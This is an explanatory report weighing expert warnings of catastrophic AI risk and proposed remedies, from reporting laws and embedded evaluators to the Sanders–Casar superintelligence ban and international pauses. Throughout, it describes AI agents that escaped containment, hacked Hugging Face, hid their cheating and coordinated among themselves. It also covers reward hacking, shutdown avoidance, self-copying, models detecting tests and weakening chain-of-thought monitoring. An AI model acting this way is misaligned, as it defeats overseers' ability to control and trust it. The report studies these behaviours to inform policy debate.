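# Expert warnings of catastrophic AI risk: how seriously to take them, and how to judge the policies proposed in response

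## The concern, the proposed remedies and the two questions they raise

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could one day kill a large part of humanity or escape human control. Others in the field consider this unlikely, or too speculative to guide policy. The concern predates the AI industry. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast that machines would one day take over from people. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, as ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have issued similar warnings, and legislators have begun to write laws with them in mind.

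### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is narrower: the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People set the threshold for a catastrophe in different places, so an estimate of catastrophic risk means little unless its threshold is known. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold far below human extinction, at a single incident in which an AI model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

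People also use the term p(doom) loosely. It is the industry's shorthand for a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

The concern is that advanced AI carries a catastrophic or existential risk large enough to deserve action. It is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. (SB 53 defines a frontier model more crudely, as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) Much of the concern is about superintelligence, a possible future AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

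### How a catastrophe might come about

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The worry starts with how developers make these systems. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He means that developers repeat a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power and end up with a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully describe. Training rewards good conduct in the situations developers thought to include, and they have to hope that it carries over to others. Alignment is the problem of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, including in unfamiliar situations.

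Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a small failure of this kind. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, assuming that this would lead it to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. A far more capable system with a similarly faulty goal might try to avoid being shut down, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. It might conceal its activity, copy itself to other computers and acquire money or computing power. By the time its developers noticed, they might no longer be able to shut it down.

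Nobody has seen that whole sequence. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, found that the systems of the day were not capable of causing a loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes in its summary of the review. In July, however, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its own had hacked into three organisations during testing. The OpenAI incident did minimal economic damage, and ABC11 reports that, according to some observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails. These incidents are good evidence for one step in the sequence, acting outside the assigned task. They are much weaker evidence that a system could withstand a determined effort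 to stop it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that this may not remain true for long. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) suggests that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

People can deliberately misuse an AI that does what it is told. A model could give a small group the specialist knowledge it needs to release a lethal pathogen, step by step, and correct the group's mistakes. The number of people capable of such an attack would then grow from a few trained experts to anyone with access to the model and the will to use it. AI can make cyberattacks easier in the same way, and there is more evidence of this. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government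 agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies have since warned that time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure is running out, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Pachocki expects misuse and loss of control to become harder to tell apart, because an agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator intended.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The statistician I.J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. It is dangerous because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, while the people who check the results still work at human pace. Eventually they must either hold up the process or approve systems they have not had time to understand. Either of the other two dangers would then be harder to catch in time. Pachocki reports that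 one important check is already weakening. OpenAI relies on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the company's tests indicate that this is becoming less reliable.

The loop in which AI helps to develop better AI has begun to form, but people are still part of it. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement is now out of date. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting for its researchers, according to the company's own account, reported by Fortune (2026). People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

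### How the warning became public

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories were to spend the time on shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, including those of Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but the laboratories did not pause. The proposal was narrower than its reputation. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the institute was not proposing a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

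Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not. The centre explained on its page for the *Statement on AI Risk* that it had kept the text short to make severe risks easier to discuss. This also let people sign who would never have agreed on a policy, so the list of names shows how far the worry had spread but is little evidence of what the signatories wanted done.

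Resignations kept the subject in public view. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

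Company leaders made related statements that week. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development should be slower than it could be.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, while Leike's drew about 6 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had by then turned against data centres, and points out that true and false warnings can spread in the same way. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence for his claim. Sceptics also had reason to distrust the warning because talk of a threat to humanity makes a company's products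 seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion by denying that his post was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Whether the worried experts are a minority is in dispute, because their share depends on the question. Fewer experts will always consider a catastrophe probable than consider it likely enough to plan for. Wording also affects their estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control.

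### The remedies, from lightest to heaviest

Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI every day, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question of what anyone should do. People have proposed many specific policies in response to the concern. These policies are called remedies below, and the main ones differ in how much freedom they leave to the developer.

Of the proposed remedies, reporting duties leave the most discretion to developers, who still decide whether to build and release a model. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish their procedures for managing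 catastrophic risk and follow them.

In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer examine its models and practices. Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in banks, and has committed Anthropic to doing this. Compulsory outside testing meets more resistance. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

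Licensing would require a developer to get permission from a public authority before training or releasing a model. The authority could refuse, so a failed test would have consequences beyond bad publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a similar proposal from Amodei, who calls for mandatory government vetting of cutting-edge systems before release. Pachocki also wants something similar, "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

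A coordinated slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately slowing frontier development by agreement or regulation without ending it. A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself, which would be a much larger request (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter on 4 September, which called on the laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly,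 2026).

The heaviest remedy is a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders promised to put before Congress after Coxon's resignation.

### Two separate questions

Anyone weighing one of these proposals has to decide whether the concern is credible and whether the remedy is a good response to it. The first question depends on facts about AI systems and the judgement of experts. The second depends on whether the remedy would work, what drawbacks it would have and whether anyone could enforce it. When the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, he was objecting to a remedy. The strength of his objection does not depend on how large the danger is.

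Ordinary life supplies all four combinations.

| | The remedy is good | The remedy is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The concern is credible** | An electrician finds scorched wiring in a house, and the owner replaces it. | A patient really has influenza and takes antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus. |
| **The concern is not credible** | A rumour of burglars is false, but the outdoor light that a family buys because of it stops visitors from tripping on the steps. | A rumour of poisoned tap water is false, and a family spends a year's savings on bottled water. |

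People take three broad positions on these questions. Supporters of a ban think the danger is great enough to prohibit superintelligence until someone shows it is safe. Supporters of a case-by-case approach find the concern credible but think each remedy must be justified on its own evidence. Sceptics think the concern is too weakly supported to guide policy.

Some people also hold the mixed positions in the table. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet he now writes that a pause then "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models about controlling stronger ones. A remedy can also be too mild. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* accepts his short timeline but criticizes his preference for starting with transparency laws, because California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light one, and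 by Amodei's own estimate there may not be that much time left. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and wants regulation, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself.

Fewer people in public debate take the opposite position, doubting the warnings but supporting the proposed remedies. Brookings came close in 2025. It judged that superintelligence was remote and that existential risk was a poor use of policymakers' time for now, but it still supported alignment research. Its reasoning was that models were already misbehaving in small ways, and that work on those faults would be worth funding even if the larger danger never arrived.

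## The case for banning superintelligent AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the fullest argument for banning superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes their thesis that building a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, leads to human extinction. They do not claim that every conceivable superintelligence would be deadly.

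### The argument step by step

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them in detail. (Danger)
2. Nobody can verify what goals a system has acquired. (Danger)
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. (Danger)
4. Humanity would get no second try. (Danger)
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence yet. (Remedy)

The conclusion that superintelligence should be banned also depends on two unstated assumptions: that a ban would stop people from building it in practice, and that a ban would do so better than any milder measure. Most objections to a ban dispute one of these assumptions.

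Few people in the field dispute that developers "grow" AI systems. Pachocki, who builds them at OpenAI, also uses that word. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies do not understand the inner workings of what they create.

The claim about goals is more contentious. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and people acquired appetites that helped them do so at the time. Once they had the technology, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy those appetites without serving their original purpose.

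The attack on Hugging Face in July gives this claim some support. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. An AI can evidently understand what people want without acting on it. But people did find those messages, which counts against the strongest version of the claim, that developers cannot discover what a system is pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the weaker version, that developers could not rely on discovering this in a system much cleverer than they are.

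A superintelligence would be better than people at strategy, persuasion and hacking, among other things. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The AI could come into conflict with people over resources or its own shutdown without hating anyone. It is still unclear how far intelligence alone can prevail against opponents who start out in control of the power stations and factories, and who may have other AI systems on their side.

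Supporters want a ban and not just better testing because they believe there is no second try. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs after launch. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over. The test that matters comes when it is strong enough, and if it fails then, nobody will be able to learn from the failure.

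A critic can answer that capabilities grow in steps, so that weaker systems fail first and people learn from them. But in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The disagreement is about whether lessons from a weak system apply to a strong one, so that each incident makes the next system safer. If they do not, developers could gain false confidence from a run of incidents that they survived and fixed.

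One can support a ban without sharing the book's near-certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent. People disagree about how high the chance must be to justify such a drastic step.

### Why expert disagreement does not reassure them

Some prominent AI scientists reject the argument, including Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng. One could object that governments should not prohibit a technology because of a claim that its own experts dispute. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dispute is a bad sign, because experts in a mature technical field do not normally disagree this much about how a machine works. They guess that practically every scientist on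 the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near an atomic bomb, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. But AI companies can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine physicists who could grow nuclear bombs without knowing how they operated. Few people would be reassured if two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the bombs might spread radiation and kill distant civilians, while the remaining third replied that somebody is always predicting doom.

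This argument works well against anyone who treats disagreement as a reason to carry on. It does less to support the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the disagreement does not prove them right and that readers have to assess the arguments. The Manhattan Project is also an uneven comparison, since those scientists were building a weapon, while AI experts disagree about whether a machine built for other purposes would turn out to be deadly. And if researchers understand their systems too poorly to promise safety, they may also understand them too poorly to be sure of extinction. That ignorance is a reason for caution, but whether caution requires a ban depends on who bears the burden of proof. Supporters of a ban place it on AI developers, as drug regulators place it on drug makers.

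### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, made this burden of proof a public demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it names a remedy, so its signatures are evidence of support for a prohibition as well as worry.

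The condition about public support does not depend on superintelligence being dangerous. Someone who expected it to be safe could still think that a few companies have no right to build it without asking everyone else. Expert disagreement usually weakens the case for a ban, but under the condition about scientific consensus it keeps the ban in place. As long as Hinton and LeCun disagree, there is no consensus that superintelligence would be safe. The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus had formed.

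### What the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In March Sanders had proposed a less direct measure, the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The September bill applies to AI systems themselves. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) describe its three categories, each with its own test.

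| Category | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | Shows any one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even internally |
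| Advanced AI | Training used 10²⁵ or more computing operations | Immediate pause, then permitted only under a federal charter |

The first precursor trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason reports that hacking is another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. A system could be illegal even if it had caused no harm.

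The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their plan, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), a system must exceed human ability to meet the definition. A machine that was only as capable as people would not meet it, but would very probably have at least one of the precursor traits.

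The pause on advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so slow hiring would prolong it. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of scientific and technical advisers would assist the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

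Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, for different reasons. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, believes superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill is very unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although 68 per cent of likely voters supported the proposal in a poll that Common Dreams reported.

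### Whether the ban would catch present systems

Some people who take the danger seriously do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. One reason to hesitate is that the precursor list is broad.

When the sponsors introduced the bill, they announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities among the traits of systems it would ban, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have, as Del Schlangen argues in Reason. Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about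 twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill covers any system that automates research, whatever the speed.

Supporters have a good reason to ban precursors because, if there is no second try, a law that applied only once somebody had built a superintelligence would come too late. Legislators therefore have to act on earlier signs, and laws often rely on such proxies. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular models and also listed features that made a rifle illegal. That list was too narrow, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without the features. The precursor list is too broad, since it covers any capacity to deceive humans, and even a chatbot that can bluff in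 a card game has some.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of small, specialised ones, but the objection is about the general-purpose models that millions of people already use. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. It would remove most of the excess breadth but not the problem itself, because the sponsors themselves say that present models automate research. A workable ban would need a measurable limit, for example on how much research AI may carry out without human review.

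### Whether a ban could hold abroad

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence. If they are right, a ban in one country protects its people only if developers elsewhere also stop. The usual objection is that China would not stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, an American ban alone would delay superintelligence by roughly seven months if Chinese developers continued at the same pace.

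Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill partly because its ban would be unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) also objects that the ban would be permanent, though he supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. The sponsors' answer to the first objection is to require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Campaigners are also trying to get several countries to legislate at once. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a British lawmaker who called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and argued for a ban on grounds of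 national sovereignty. A country might want a domestic ban for that reason even if others refused, though it would still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere.

A treaty is therefore the remedy that fits the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Its proponents admit that governments will not adopt it immediately.

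Such a treaty could cap the computing power used to train any AI. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are relatively easy for inspectors to find and count. But as Finke points out, a cap would not stop progress, because better algorithms and training data get more out of the same amount of computing power. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect.

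Governments already accept intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Finke attributes this to how much they feared nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be comparably afraid. Trump showed no sign of such fear in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Whether a treaty can be enforced therefore depends partly on whether leaders find the concern credible, because those who don't will refuse inspections.

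A treaty also needs a way to end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the agreement can lapse. An expert council could decide when AI had become safe enough, but companies would work to pass the council's tests whether or not the danger had passed, and others might try to keep the limits after it had. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre to be built took about that long, so the other parties would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

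### Lost benefits and the power of the enforcer

An effective ban would also prevent whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. Casar hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from the AI that the bill would still allow, and a small model for analysing scans would be unaffected. But research that relies on the largest general-purpose models would have to wait for the department. Little would be lost if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, but if they are wrong, the loss could be very large and would grow every year.

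Their argument applies to current techniques and the present understanding of AI, so it does not justify a permanent ban. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further than either because its ban has no end. Its supporters can reply that Congress could always repeal it. They can also cite Finke's point that developers who were confident a treaty would expire could spend the interval preparing to speed up afterwards. That is a reason to tie the end of a ban to evidence of safety instead of a date, but it does not explain why the bill should have no end.

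The remaining objection is that the enforcer could misuse its power. The new department would decide which companies received charters and which projects went ahead. An administration could use that power to reward allies or protect established firms. One that wanted to win a race to superintelligence might enforce the ban on everyone except its own contractors. Finke describes some treaty proposals under which each signatory would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could shut down AI development by withholding it.

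Supporters reply that a few companies already have this kind of power and answer to fewer people. Common Dreams reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down other AI companies because of "the concentration of power these labs represent". Casar adds that companies in no other industry set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. The objection is weaker against the ban on superintelligence, which gives officials no permits to hand out, than against the charter system for advanced AI, in which officials would decide which companies get charters.

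## The case for taking the risk seriously and judging each remedy separately

Many people who find the concern credible do not want to prohibit superintelligence. They think the size of the danger depends on how developers and governments behave, so they ask how much danger each remedy would remove and what drawbacks it would have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing, or legally required, to hold the model back. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

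Supporters of a ban disagree with Amodei mainly about what people can learn from present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from a weak AI apply to one strong enough to take over. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", because they can already deceive, cheat and hack. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown would make superintelligence safer if he is right, but would mostly just delay it if Yudkowsky and Soares are. The Hugging Face attack gives researchers plenty to study, but no experiment on present models can prove that a fix will work in a much more capable one.

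### The employees' request for tools

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had more than 1,300 signatures by September. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They concluded that society may need "the option to buy time", which it currently lacks.

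A person who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary could still sign, because an option can be worth having even if nobody uses it. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that people who privately see a need for coordination would know that others see it too. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing in a personal comment that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. The signatures are much stronger evidence of support for building the tools than of support for Gao's view.

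The signatories did not specify the tools. A slowdown would need at least a way to count advanced chips, a way to check what a data centre is training, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Such tools would also make a slowdown easier to impose, so someone who distrusts governments has a reason to oppose even this modest request.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further than the employees in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. Some of the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm that they have done so.

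His plan begins with embedded evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, inside every frontier company. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They would also examine the training process as well as finished models, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI has since made the same commitment as Anthropic. The other steps depend on the evaluators, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check whether the company is keeping it.

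Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In November he said the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. The steps need not happen in order, so a failure of the talks with China would not be a reason to withdraw the evaluators.

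In November Amodei also outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The first few elements resemble duties in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic released in June. It would make developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. The speed limits are new and much more demanding. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

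The evaluators in this plan can inspect and warn, but they cannot halt work. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor who can, and a named person accountable for each consequential decision. They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. A laboratory that needed one month to build a model and three to check it would have to explain how its checks were keeping up with development. Any company could publish these figures immediately, without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. Publication is therefore a useful first remedy for anyone unsure about the larger ones, although a company could still publish alarming numbers and carry on.

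### OpenAI's version

A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News. These would include common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting rules and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wants countries to take compatible approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

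Altman acknowledges that monitoring and safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) are a significant burden, but he considers them well worth it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree on most of what should be done. They differ somewhat on who has to do it, since OpenAI is prepared to work with other laboratories with or without government support.

### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

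The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most ambitious proposal for a slowdown. The non-profit, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, previously wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. It calls its new scenario, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

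Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the plan's main stages. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, they pause frontier development until 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

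The plan would still let the world change greatly, although critics who want faster development have dismissed it as doom-mongering. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth roughly doubling every year and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan's weakness is political, because the agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections and a five-year pause, during which either side could become rich and powerful by breaking it. Someone can share the AI Futures Project's fears and still think that effort is better spent on evaluators or reporting laws, which do not depend on such an agreement surviving.

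### If-then commitments

People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government decides in advance what must be done if testing shows that a model has a certain capability. For example, if a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen, the developer might have to tighten security or halt training. A developer whose models never reach that level doesn't have to take these steps, so a sceptic should expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

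*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, applies the idea to a whole industry. Under their proposal, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They analyse the capability, add safeguards, and resume when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Because its competitors pause too, a company that reports a danger in its own model falls less far behind them.

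Stock exchanges have a similar rule, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. They suspend trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. But exchanges can measure price movements exactly, whereas AI capabilities are harder to measure. A model can pass a test because it lacks the capability, because the testers failed to draw it out, or because the model detected that it was being tested. If-then commitments are therefore only as reliable as the measurements behind them, and they work best with thresholds set well below the dangerous level.

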